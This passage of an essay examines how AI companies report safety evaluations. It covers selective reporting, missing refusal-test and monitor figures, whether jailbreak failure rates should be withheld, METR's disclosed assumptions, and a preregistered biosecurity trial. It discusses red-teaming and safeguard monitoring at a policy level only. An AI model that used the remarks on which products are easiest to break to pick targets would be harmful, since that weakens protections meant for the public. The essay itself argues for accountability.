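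A critic can accept all this and still distrust the results, because each company chooses the test set, the passing standard, most of the outside testers and the findings it publishes, and it also earns money from the release. Without falsifying anything, a company could run five tests and report only the three with good results, or set the passing score after seeing the results, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

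Google DeepMind said in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that outside evaluations had "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing severe risks. It didn't name the evaluators or give any figure for how well its biological safeguards worked, so readers can't check the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic exposed themselves to more criticism by publishing failures as well as successes, but that isn't a reason to trust them less.

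Many of the missing figures would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI omitted the number of prompts in its refusal tests, which wouldn't help anyone build a jailbreak. It also hasn't published how often its monitor blocks harmless biology in ordinary traffic, a figure that matters mainly to honest users. Google could have reported its red teams' hours and success rate for Deep Think without describing any of their techniques.

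The companies have a stronger case for withholding some failure rates. If one product were clearly easier to break, publishing its score could direct attackers to it. The institute found that protection varies between developers, so this is a real concern. But a determined attacker can find the weakest product by trying several, and customers and governments can't press a company to improve if they don't know it is behind. A reasonable compromise would be to give the sensitive figures to a government institute first and publish them once the company has fixed the weakness.

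Outside evaluators can also disclose how they depend on a company. METR, a research nonprofit, tested GPT-5 for risks from autonomous behaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, METR asked for background information about the model's training and listed the assumptions behind its conclusions, along with the assurances from OpenAI that supported them. Readers could see how much depended on these assurances, though they could still have been false. The company documents contain no comparable list from any outside evaluator of the biological safeguards.

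The laboratory trial offers another way to publish sensitive work. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants began and their analysis plan before learning which group was which. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on that board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers published their analysis code and reported a disappointing main result. A company could test a filter in much the same way by agreeing on the examples and the passing score with an outside body in advance, publishing the result whatever it was, and keeping the examples secret.
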